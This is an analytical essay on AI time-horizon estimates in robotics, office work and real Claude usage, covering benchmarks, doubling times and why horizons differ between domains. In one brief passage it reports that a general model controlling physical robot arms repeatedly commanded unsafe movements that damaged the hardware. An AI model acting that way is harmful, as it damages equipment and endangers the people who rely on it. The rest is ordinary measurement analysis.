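RLBench tasks last about 5 to 20 seconds. If they all took 10 seconds, a policy (the program that chooses the robot's movements) that scored 90% would have a horizon of about two minutes at METR's usual slope of 0.6, or 36 seconds at a slope of 1.2. Both horizons are well above the length of the longest task. METR could not measure the slope because it had no success rates for individual tasks, and it lists collecting them as a future experiment.

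The task lengths also measure how long a simulated arm takes in a demonstration, not how long a person would take to do the same task. If a person needs two seconds for something the arm does in ten, the horizon is five times too long.

The policies on the leaderboard also learn from demonstrations of the same tasks they are tested on, while a person timed for METR's software suite gets an unfamiliar problem. Simulators leave out some difficulties of real hardware. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) mentions arms that sag and cameras that drift out of calibration. An RLBench horizon therefore describes practiced, seconds-long movements in a simplified simulation.

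### The two-minute coffee horizon

In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

This figure appears to come from an experiment in which a person stood in for the robot. Phil, who posts on the forum LessWrong as philh, sent Claude photos from a London flat, followed its written instructions, and described the result in *can claude teach me to make coffee*. Claude tried the living room and the bathroom before it found the kitchen. It mistook cocoa powder for coffee and a saucepan for a kettle, noticed both errors, and eventually had Phil boil the water in the saucepan.

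A comment under the post turns this into a time horizon. It counts three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without help: getting lost between rooms, confusing two burners, and apparently taking some other containers for milk bottles. The commenter guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. With a constant failure rate, as in the driving estimates, the horizon is

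(7 minutes / 3) × ln 2 ≈ 1.6 minutes

The 95% confidence interval runs from 33 seconds to eight minutes and accounts only for random variation. The commenter thought Claude might have corrected the milk mistake if Phil had sent another photo. With two mistakes instead of three, the horizon would be 2.4 minutes.

Other people repeated the test in their own kitchens. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, and GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one possible failure, although that kitchen was next to the front door. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 failed badly. These single runs can't rank the models' horizons, because even a perfect seven-minute run shows only that the horizon is longer than about 1.6 minutes, with 95% confidence.

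The figure measures how well a model sees and plans, since a person did all the physical work. A robot would also have to open the jar and pour boiling water.

### A hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest in simulated houses, has much longer tasks than RLBench. The 2026 edition gave a wheeled robot with two arms 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control, and the demonstrations lasted 5.9 minutes on average. An attempt fully succeeds only if it meets every goal condition within 1.5 times the average length of the demonstrations.

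He, Ye and colleagues report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) that the winning team fully completed 48.2% of its attempts in the official test, which had 20 attempts at each task. Their entry came second with 41.2%. The 2025 winner managed 12.4% on 50 tasks. The robots worked without human help in both years.

Both leading entries in 2025 used vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. He and colleagues used a world action model, which also predicts what the cameras will see next.

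They also report results on the 50 tasks from 2025, so the two years can be compared directly. Demonstrations of these tasks average 6.6 minutes, and the table uses that average as the length of every task.

| | 2025 winner | He and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full success on the same 50 tasks | 11.2% | 38.1% |
| Horizon if β = 0.6 | 36 seconds | 3.8 minutes |
| Horizon if β = 1.2 | 2.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |

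The contests were about a year apart, so the horizon doubled every four and a half months assuming the shallower slope and every nine months assuming the steeper one. The later robot also had less time, because the 2025 time limit was twice the length of the average demonstration.

Length explains only part of what makes these tasks hard. He and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the robot's speed and found 60 tasks on which both succeeded at least once from the same starting position. Demonstrations of those tasks averaged 313 seconds, so the other 40 averaged about 409 seconds. Longer tasks were harder on average, but 30% is a small difference in length between tasks with some success and tasks with none. In three rounds of tests, the robot picked up trash in all 30 attempts, attached a camera to a tripod in two, and never cleaned a trumpet.

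The precision a physical task requires seems to affect its difficulty for robots at least as much as its length does. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) reviewed failures on ten tasks for their 2025 and 2026 entries. Errors in the order of steps fell by about half, from 13.0 episodes to 6.7, while dexterity failures, such as missed grasps, rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2. If success in a five-minute task depends on a two-second grasp, the task's length is a poor measure of its difficulty.

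### Practiced tasks and slow operators

BEHAVIOR changes the positions of objects between attempts, but teams train on the same tasks they are tested on. Even small changes can make a policy fail. Larchenko and colleagues' score for cooking bacon, which includes partial credit, fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test attempts, the bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in any training demonstration.

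Results that teams measure themselves can also differ from official ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports full success in 45.4% of 1,000 attempts on the public test arrangements. In the official test on unseen arrangements, a system of the same name scored 32.0%. The results of He and colleagues were almost identical on public and unseen arrangements.

People take longer to do a task by remote control than by hand, so the human times are too long. On the 60 tasks above, He and colleagues' robot took 275 seconds with one speed control and 211 with the other, which was faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks. But Rivière and Denain's February 2026 survey of robots outside simulation, *Where Autonomy Works*, found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as a person working by hand. If BEHAVIOR's operators were similarly slow, a horizon of four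 or five minutes corresponds to about 25 to 100 seconds of housework done by hand.

General-purpose language models have started to compete with specialized policies, but they take a long time. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra practice 14 tasks on which their own policy was weak. Astra's average score, with partial credit, was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. Astra's runs took about 17 times as long as the events they simulated, because the simulation pauses while Astra thinks. In another test, cited by He and colleagues, Astra prepared from demonstrations and then completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task.

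### General models on physical arms

The physical world doesn't pause while a model controlling a robot thinks. Leet and colleagues had nine general-purpose models control a physical two-armed robot on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task and up to 40 actions per attempt. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, including partial credit. It was also the slowest, and sometimes held an arm in a strained position for so long while thinking that the arm overheated and the attempt ended early.

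Success depended heavily on the task. The five strongest models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. In 180 attempts to stand bottles upright, the models got one bottle upright six times and never two. The bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach, a difficulty that would not add much to the time a person needs for the job.

Leet and colleagues also describe two other tests of Astra on physical robot arms. In one, Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task setups, but each run took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. In the other, a different team stopped after 33 trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

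How a model is connected to a robot can matter as much as the model itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models completed between 0 and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when they chose each movement of the arm themselves. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, although the latter did better still on its own. In another experiment, Anthropic found that Claude could program a robot dog to get behind a beach ball, but not to knock it back to the starting point with enough control.

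Specialized policies are more reliable on physical robots, but researchers usually test them on short tasks with few attempts. *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) describes a three-armed robot that hung up a towel in 19 of 25 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be about 57% to 89%. At a slope of 0.6, that range alone makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of eight.

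The same experiment shows why a robot's working time can't replace human time as a measure of task length. A new training method cut the average successful towel-hanging run from 150 seconds to 84, with about the same success rate. If researchers used those times as task lengths, the faster robot would appear to have a horizon just over half as long. In *RoboEval* (2025), the fastest policies took 3 to 10 times as long as human demonstrators, while He and colleagues' robot was faster than its demonstrators.

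### Hours of short tasks

The longest robot demonstrations repeat one short task many times. Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins, about one every 100 seconds, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. The robot worked at roughly 60% of human speed, so a person would need about a minute to fold one.

In METR's terms, the robot did a one-minute task 850 times. If its failure rate stayed constant, it would have an even chance of folding 115 napkins in a row without an error, nearly two hours of human work. But 115 people could fold one napkin each, and a badly folded napkin doesn't make the next one harder. In a long household task, a mistake can make later steps harder, as when Larchenko and colleagues' robot sometimes skipped a step and then reached a closed fridge with both hands full.

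A robot can be very good at repeating a short task without being able to do long ones. *RL-100* (2025) reports a robot that completed a short pushing task 20 times while the human expert who had trained it completed it 17 times. Such throughput matters in a factory, but it doesn't show whether the robot could do a task that takes an hour from start to finish.

The table compares the BEHAVIOR winner and Gemini 4 Argon with company results from Rivière and Denain's survey.

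| Task | Time for a person | Success rate | Attempts | New to the robot? | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR 2026, winner (simulated) | 5.9 minutes by remote control | 48.2% | 2,000 | New object positions, practiced tasks | None |
| Six tabletop tasks, Gemini 4 Argon | Not timed | 48.4% with partial credit | 120 | No task-specific training | None |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, Physical Intelligence | Not given | 95% | Not given | Folded 50 new items in a new home in a separate test | Not given |
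| Sorting packages, Figure | Not given | About 95% | One hour of work | No new package types or sites | Not given |
| Folding napkins, DYNA | About 1 minute | 99.4% | Over 850 | Worked in new places in separate tests | None |
| Folding towels for laundry customers, DYNA | Not given | 99% accepted | 200,000 | Uniform items | Not given |

Figure's robot was about four times slower than a worker, so its hour of sorting equaled about 15 minutes of human work. The company Loki Robotics reported more than six months of eight-hour cleaning shifts, but operators had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations. Without knowing how often operators took over, nobody can calculate how long the robots work unaided.

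Success rates also fall when the work becomes more varied. Physical Intelligence's robots folded harder items such as jeans 75% of the time, and their success rate averaged about 52% on a set of difficult challenges, including unlocking a door with a key. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain had found no robot that could clean a whole kitchen after a meal or cook a complete simple meal from raw ingredients. Success at tasks like these would extend a robot's time horizon towards an hour.

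### Is there a doubling time for robots?

Leet and colleagues report that performance on their six tasks doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. They fitted the trend as METR does, but to the average score instead of a time horizon, which they could not calculate without human completion times. Unlike a time horizon, the score has a maximum, so a score of 48.4% can double only once more.

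The best evidence that robot time horizons are growing is the rise in BEHAVIOR scores, which gives a doubling time of about four and a half to nine months. That estimate uses only two contests, with practiced tasks and slow human operators, and it assumes a slope. The scores show that robots are improving quickly in simulation, but they are not enough to support a doubling time for physical work.

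Researchers could estimate how steeply success on BEHAVIOR falls with task length by fitting METR's curve to published data. A paper by He and colleagues gives success rates for all 100 tasks, and the organizers publish the average length of each task's demonstrations. Timing a few people doing the same chores by hand would then show how much remote control inflates the human times.

To measure a time horizon for real robots, researchers would need tasks that take a person from ten seconds to an hour, in rooms and with objects absent from the training data. In the longer tasks, later steps should depend on earlier ones, so that repeating a short task doesn't count as completing a long one. Researchers would have to count any human help as a failure and record when it happened. They would also need to test successive systems on the same tasks, preferably with the same robot, so that better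 hardware isn't mistaken for better AI.

Hour-long tasks would take up most of the testing time. A full test could take 500 hours per system if it included ten such tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the robot were five times slower than a person. Resetting the room after each attempt would add to that. Larchenko and colleagues could run 1,000 simulated attempts in about 20 hours on eight machines for $300, so simulated trends will probably remain much better documented than physical ones.

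## Office and professional tasks

Much office work produces text, such as a staff schedule or a project report, so testing models on it costs far less than testing robots. Grading is harder, because no program can check whether a report would satisfy an employer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, had people rate models' answers to tasks from their own occupations. It found that the models' success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer.

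### Thousands of tasks, judged by workers

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people do in each occupation. Of its 18,786 tasks, GPT-4 classified 11,768 as ones where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and including all the information needed for an answer. The survey covers nearly the full range of US occupations, while OpenAI's GDPval, one of the benchmarks in BRIDGE, covers 44.

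In one five-minute task, a waiter has to write three bills for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. One model mistakenly charged full price for the discounted calamari. In one week-long task, a training specialist has to design a nine-month program for future managers at a manufacturing firm on a $150,000 budget.

Mertens and colleagues collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. For each example, five models wrote answers, and one person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated all five without knowing that AI had written them. The rater scored from 1 to 9 how a hypothetical manager would view each answer. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient and the manager could use it unedited, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

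The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours, and 80% of the estimates fell between half an hour and 25 hours.

The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings of answers to 6,648 tasks. An earlier version, from April, had 17,205 ratings and just over 3,000 tasks. In both, 60% of the answers scored at least 7.

### A nearly flat curve

For that standard, the July data give

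log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length)

The paper does not state the unit of time, but it must be minutes. Entering the median length into the formula as 165 minutes gives a success rate of 60%, which matches the average, while entering it as 2.75 hours would give 71%.

The table compares this curve with that of a model that has a two-hour horizon and METR's usual slope of 0.6.

| Task length | Office tasks, all 41 models | Two-hour horizon, β = 0.6 |
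|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 7% |

METR measures the slope per doubling of task length, while this formula gives it per tenfold increase. Multiplying by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) converts the formula's 0.27 to a slope of 0.08 per doubling, and the April version's 0.31 to 0.09. Both are far below 0.25, the cutoff below which METR excludes data from its horizon estimates.

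The formula still gives a horizon of about 100 hours, the task length at which the log-odds reach zero (log₁₀(task length in minutes) = 1.02/0.27). The April fit, 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(task length), gives about 55 hours. The two curves differ by at most about two percentage points for tasks between five minutes and 40 hours, yet one horizon is nearly twice the other. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by only 0.08, which is about two percentage points of success near the 50% mark, so a two-point gain doubles the horizon.

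The 80% horizon on the July curve is less than three seconds, about 140,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's software tasks, the 80% horizon is only about five times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Raising the required quality has a similar effect. The horizons below follow from the fits that Mertens and colleagues report for each standard.

| Required quality | Answers that met it | Slope per doubling | 50% horizon |
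|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 0.08 | 100 hours |
| Average worker | 49.7% | 0.08 | 2.6 hours |
| Better than average | 27.0% | 0.06 | 0.2 seconds |

When the curve is this flat, the horizon mostly reflects the average success rate, but in a misleading unit. It is close to the length of a typical task only when the average is near 50%. If the average is a little above 50%, the horizon is longer than almost every task in the survey, and if the average is well below 50%, the horizon is a fraction of a second. The success rate at a given task length, such as 63% for one-hour tasks, is more informative and much more stable.

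### A fast doubling time from modest gains

Mertens and colleagues found that progress resembled a "rising tide", their term for progress on a flat curve, where success rates on short and long tasks rise together. They call progress on a steep curve a "crashing wave", because tasks near the horizon go from almost certain failure to almost certain success in a short time. Among the best models of each period, success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks from five minutes to 24 hours, success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

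That corresponds to a doubling time of only 2.7 months, which is faster than most of METR's estimates for other domains. The doubling time is the slope divided by the yearly gain in log-odds:

0.093 / 0.411 = 0.23 years, or 2.7 months

The slope is 0.093 because this fit uses only the leading models and allows for their release dates. If the slope were 0.6 and the gain in log-odds the same, the doubling time would be about 18 months. The doubling time is therefore short because the curve is flat. Mertens and colleagues make the same point with a diagram, and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

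The two measures can give opposite results about where progress is fastest. The doubling time is 1.6 months for answers better than an average worker's, shorter than for minimally sufficient ones. But the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve at the higher standard, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for minimally sufficient answers.

Revising the data also changed the trend. In April, Mertens and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.9 to 4.6 months that excludes the new estimate. They had also put the leading models' 50% horizon at three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024, whereas the July fit implies about 31 hours. This roughly ninefold change reflects a difference of only about seven percentage points in estimated success on tasks of that length.

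The July fit gives the leading models a horizon of about 1,400 hours by the third quarter of 2025. Very few tasks in the survey take even a tenth as long.

### Differences between occupations

Success varies more between types of work than between short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into O*NET's 22 job families, eight of which appear below. A negative slope means success rose slightly with length.

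| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Average task length | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | −0.02 |
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | 0.12 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 0.02 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 0.04 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 0.08 |
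| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 0.09 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | 0.10 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | −0.02 |

The range was wider in April, from 47% for legal work to 73% for installation and repair, but the 73% figure came from only 120 ratings. The survey includes only the written side of installation and repair jobs, so a high score there doesn't mean that models can repair machines.

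Success rates clearly fell as tasks got longer in 11 of the 22 families. In the other 11, the data are consistent with no relation between success and task length. In legal work, the success rate is almost exactly 50% and barely changes with task length, so the horizon could be any length.

Part of the overall slope comes from the mix of occupations. Engineers and programmers have longer tasks than office clerks, and models do worse on those tasks. When Mertens and colleagues compared only tasks within the same occupation, the slope fell to 0.05.

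All 22 families have slopes well below METR's cut-off, and their 95% confidence intervals also stay below it. In April, personal care had exceeded the cut-off with a slope of 0.28, but this fell to 0.12 with more ratings. The result for computer and mathematical work is the most surprising, because its slope of 0.09 is less than a sixth of METR's usual value for software. Some of these tasks involve planning or training rather than programming, but such a large gap within one field still suggests that much of the curve's flatness comes from how the survey works, and may not be a general property of office work.

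### Could the survey have flattened the curve?

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference from METR. They refitted METR's data in the same form as their own and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase, or 0.33 per doubling. This is lower than METR's usual 0.6, probably because the refit combines weak and strong models. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, which have no equivalent in O*NET, reduced the slope per doubling only to 0.30. Fitting a separate curve to each model in the survey did not make the curves consistently steeper.

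Random errors in the reported times would also flatten the curve. To find out how large these errors must be to explain the gap, Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope and added increasingly large errors to the times. The slope fell to the one they had found only when the typical error reached a factor of 5.5. METR's own estimates of task length were typically off by about a factor of two. Survey participants may be less accurate, but random errors probably explain only part of the gap.

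A mismatch between the reported time and the work required would be harder to detect. A specialist who says that a leadership program takes a week to design may be including meetings, research and several drafts, while the model only has to write a 700-word outline from facts it already has. If a person could write most of the requested answers in 20 minutes to three hours, rather than the reported 30 minutes to 25 hours, the slope calculated from the shorter times would be about 0.14 instead of 0.08. It is also unclear whether a "week" means 40 working hours or 168 calendar hours.

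Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit could only have made the curve steeper, because it would hurt answers to long tasks most. That is true if raters expected the complete product, but if they accepted an outline, the limit would have made long tasks easier. Most answers were well short of the limit.

The grading raises a similar problem. One task asked for a staff training session with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The paper's example of a good response mentions links to the guide and quiz but contains neither. Nobody ran the training session, so a plan that would fail in practice could still get a high score.

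Random grading errors make success look less dependent on task length. If raters rejected 20% of good answers and accepted 30% of bad ones, a real fall in success from 80% to 40% would appear as a fall from 70% to 50%. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, because raters who failed one of the four attention checks produced almost the same slope as those who passed them all. But careful raters can also miss flaws, which are probably harder to spot in a week-long project than in a restaurant bill. If raters accept more bad answers on long tasks, that could flatten the curve considerably. Several experts could test this independently by carrying out the plans, or at least checking them in detail, to see whether the failures that raters missed are concentrated among the long tasks.

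The most fundamental limitation is the selection of tasks. GPT-5 removed examples that needed missing information or anything other than a written answer, and raters could reject examples they found unrealistic. The survey therefore leaves out opening files, using software, and going back and forth with colleagues, which often make office tasks long and easy to get wrong. In an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that AI could take over today.

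The survey is good evidence that models can write acceptable answers to a wide range of self-contained workplace questions, but much weaker evidence that they can do a week of someone's job.

### Horizons from real use

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) examines work people already bring to Anthropic's Claude models, rather than tasks written for a survey. It analyzes a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million exchanges from its API, the programming interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The data cover one week in November 2025, when people mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary.

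Claude read each transcript, matched it to an O*NET task, estimated how long a competent person would need without AI, and judged whether the work had succeeded. Appel and colleagues then averaged the results for each O*NET task and fitted a line relating success to human time.

| | METR's tasks | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 2 hours | 3.5 hours | 19 hours |
| Who chose the tasks | Researchers | Mostly businesses | Users |
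| How Claude worked | Alone, with tools | One request and one reply | In conversation |
| Source of human times | Mostly timed attempts | Claude's estimates | Claude's estimates |
| Judge of success | Mostly programs | Claude | Claude |
| Average success rate | Not comparable | 49% | 67% |

Through the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If typical tasks in those two groups take half an hour and six hours, the slope is about 0.17, steeper than in the MIT survey but below METR's cut-off. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the 19-hour figure is an extrapolation.

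The API horizon also depends on how the fitted line weights different tasks. The average API request would take a person 1.7 hours, and 49% of requests succeeded. A fitted line always passes through the average of its data, so a line that counted every request equally would cross 50% at less than 1.7 hours. The published horizon of 3.5 hours probably comes from a line that gives rare types of task as much weight as common ones. Counting every request equally could make the API horizon as short as METR's or shorter.

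### Users choose the tasks and help with them

METR gives every model the same tasks, while users decide what to ask Claude. If they avoid requests they expect to fail, the observed success rate will be higher than Claude's rate on all the work they could have given it. This effect is probably strongest for long tasks, because users waste more time when they explain a day's work to a model that can't do it. The long tasks in the data would then be unusually suitable for Claude, so its success rate would appear to fall more slowly with task length and the estimated time horizon would be longer.

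Selection also makes trends hard to measure. Appel and colleagues note that people may respond to a better model by giving it harder versions of the same tasks. Success rates, and therefore measured horizons, could then stay the same even though models had improved.

Claude.ai users also contribute to the work, since they can split a large task into parts, point out errors and ask for another draft. The average conversation involved work that would take a person 3.1 hours alone, and Claude estimated that the user and Claude together spent about 15 minutes on it. A horizon based on these conversations therefore describes what a person and Claude can do together, while METR's describes what the model can do by itself.

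Results also vary with the user's experience. In data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded 3 to 4 percentage points more often than newer users on similar tasks. On a curve as flat as the MIT survey's, four points would make the horizon about four times longer, with no change in the model. The experienced users may have learned to write better requests, or people who were getting poor results may have stopped using Claude.

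API exchanges have the opposite problem, because Appel and colleagues could not link a request to earlier or later ones. An exchange from the middle of a long job therefore counts as a separate task. Claude may be judging a failure that a later request corrected, or only a small part of a project that would take a person days. The API data could therefore understate the horizon for the jobs businesses use Claude to do.

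### Claude as its own judge

Claude usually can't tell from a transcript whether a program worked after the user copied it, or whether a client accepted a report. When judging an answer, it may also miss the same mistakes it missed when writing it. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and used other test data for the API. They describe the measures as directionally accurate but not exact. The measures are accurate enough to support the finding that success falls with task length, but not to locate where such a flat curve reaches 50%.

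The estimates of time and success come from the same transcripts, so their errors may be related. If a long, polished reply made a task look longer and more successful, success would appear to fall less with task length than it really does. Appel and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude's time estimates correlated with the time people spent on software tasks, but a correlation doesn't rule out estimates that are consistently too long or too short.

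Anthropic could check both measures by asking users whether they had used the result and how long similar work had taken them before. To measure a trend, it would also need to run successive models on a fixed sample of past requests, so that changes in what people ask for don't affect the trend. The sample would soon need longer tasks. Anthropic (2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that Claude carried out as an agent, and that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI.

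## Why absolute horizons differ so much between domains

By late 2026, estimated time horizons ranged from a few minutes for simulated housework to about a working week for software. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Researchers have proposed five main reasons for the differences: people are unusually fast at some kinds of work, models are poor at vision and movement, training favors work that a program can check, some tasks require more steps per hour, and some depend on knowledge that models lack.

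These causes can act together, and their effects multiply, so several moderate causes can produce a large gap between two domains. For example, three causes that each make a horizon four times shorter would together make it 64 times shorter.

### People as an uneven yardstick

A time horizon compares a machine with a person, so it depends on how good people are at the work. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play board games well than to give them a small child's ability to see and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People can pick up a cup in a second but need minutes to multiply two long numbers.

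If this explanation is right, horizons should be longer in domains where people are slower. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives examples from both extremes. AI systems fail at some simple problems in spatial reasoning and everyday physics that people solve very quickly, but they quickly do rote mathematics that would take a person an extremely long time. Ho adds that models can find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

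Chess is the extreme case. Ho cites an estimate by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs would have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and would have horizons of about a decade now. People earn higher chess ratings when they think for longer, so the estimate treats a program's horizon as the time a person would have to think to match it.

The horizon depends heavily on how much extra time helps the human player. Suppose a program is rated 800 points above a player who gains 100 points with each doubling of thinking time. The player needs eight doublings to catch up, which turns a three-hour game into 768 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If each doubling adds only 50 points, the player needs 16 doublings, or about a century of full-time work. Ho calls the link speculative and thinks the decade-long figure is probably wrong, since nobody knows how well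 people would play with that much time. Still, chess programs were clearly far ahead of other software in the 1990s, and their long horizons could not be used to predict when a computer could do an hour of office work.

Driving fits the explanation based on human speed less well. People drive mostly by sight and habit, yet in July 2025 Tesla's system had a longer horizon than any model had for software. Driving is also repetitive, however, so it is not a clear counterexample. The explanation is hard to test because, without a separate measure of how difficult a task is for a machine, almost any gap can be attributed to human speed after the fact.

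Even within software, task length is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the same is true of computer-use tasks, a model with a two-minute horizon there may need only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes. Part of the gap between computer use and software could then be a small difference in ability that looks large when measured in minutes.

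### Weak perception and control

In visual computer use, a model may know what to do but misread the screen or miss the button. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons names poor perception as one reason for the 40- to 100-fold gap between time horizons in software and in visual computer use. If poor perception were the main reason, computer-use horizons should be far longer when a model receives a text list of every button and its position.

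On OSWorld, that kind of help made GPT-4V's horizon only about three times longer. This is limited evidence because it comes from one weak model, but it suggests that perception explains a modest part of the gap in computer use.

Perception and control probably matter more in robotics, where dexterity failures persisted between the two BEHAVIOR contests even as planning improved. But poor dexterity can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's coffee-making horizon was only about two minutes even though a person did all the physical work.

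Models answer most questions about hour-long videos correctly, so they don't lack visual ability in general. But those questions are usually about what happened, and a model could answer them well while still being poor at telling exactly where something is now, which a robot or a computer-use agent has to do.

### Training data and automatic checking

Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works best when a program can do the scoring. A program can test code or check a numerical answer in seconds, while it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. Code and mathematics also have large public archives of worked examples, but no archive of similar size exists for hand movements or mouse clicks.

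Chess fits this explanation perfectly. A program can play against itself as often as its developers like, and the rules determine who won.

The explanation also predicts a gap within a single field, between work that a program can check and work that needs expert judgment. To look for this gap in AI research, Kinniment and colleagues at METR gave models both kinds of task for their November 2026 update. In one judgment task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another judgment task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

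Models are improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This bar is presumably lower than the standard for a design METR would use, since otherwise the rating would conflict with the staff's verdict.

METR has seen the same contrast within individual models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) later called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up "on verifiable tasks", but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

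OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. The employees' tasks are both more difficult and harder to check, so this result doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

A study of code review allows a rough estimate of the gap, which none of these comparisons gives in minutes. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. If an agent passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those changes, its success rate falls to 35%. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, that makes its horizon about five times shorter.

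Two cases don't fit the explanation that automatic checking leads to longer horizons. A script checks every OSWorld task, but horizons there were among the shortest. In the MIT office survey, people judged the answers, yet the models succeeded on most tasks, almost regardless of length. The survey is weak evidence against the explanation because the graders may have been lenient. OSWorld is stronger evidence that automatic checking isn't enough by itself.

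Developers' choices about what to train for may matter more. METR pointed out in its January note that any task with automatic grading can become a training exercise, but developers still have to build the exercises and pay for the attempts. In a study of whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted. It found no such acceleration on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Models had no external tools on that benchmark, and recent training had not focused on working that way.

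METR notes that nearly all benchmarks consist of tasks that are cheap to run and score, and that people may build them mainly in fields where they expect quick progress. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks in METR's comparison cover few of the skills that either needs. The full range of horizons is therefore probably wider than the published range, with more short horizons.

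### Dependent steps and Ord's half-life

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can give a machine very different numbers of chances to fail. Ord used the idea of repeated chances to fail to explain why success falls with task length on METR's software tasks. His model assumes a constant failure rate, as the driving estimates do, but measures it per minute of human work. Each AI system then has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon.

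Suppose a task consists of steps that must all succeed. Doubling the task's length then squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Only the total length matters, so an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one 60-minute task or six ten-minute tasks.

The model predicts horizons at other success rates with no further assumptions. The horizon at success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, which for 80% gives

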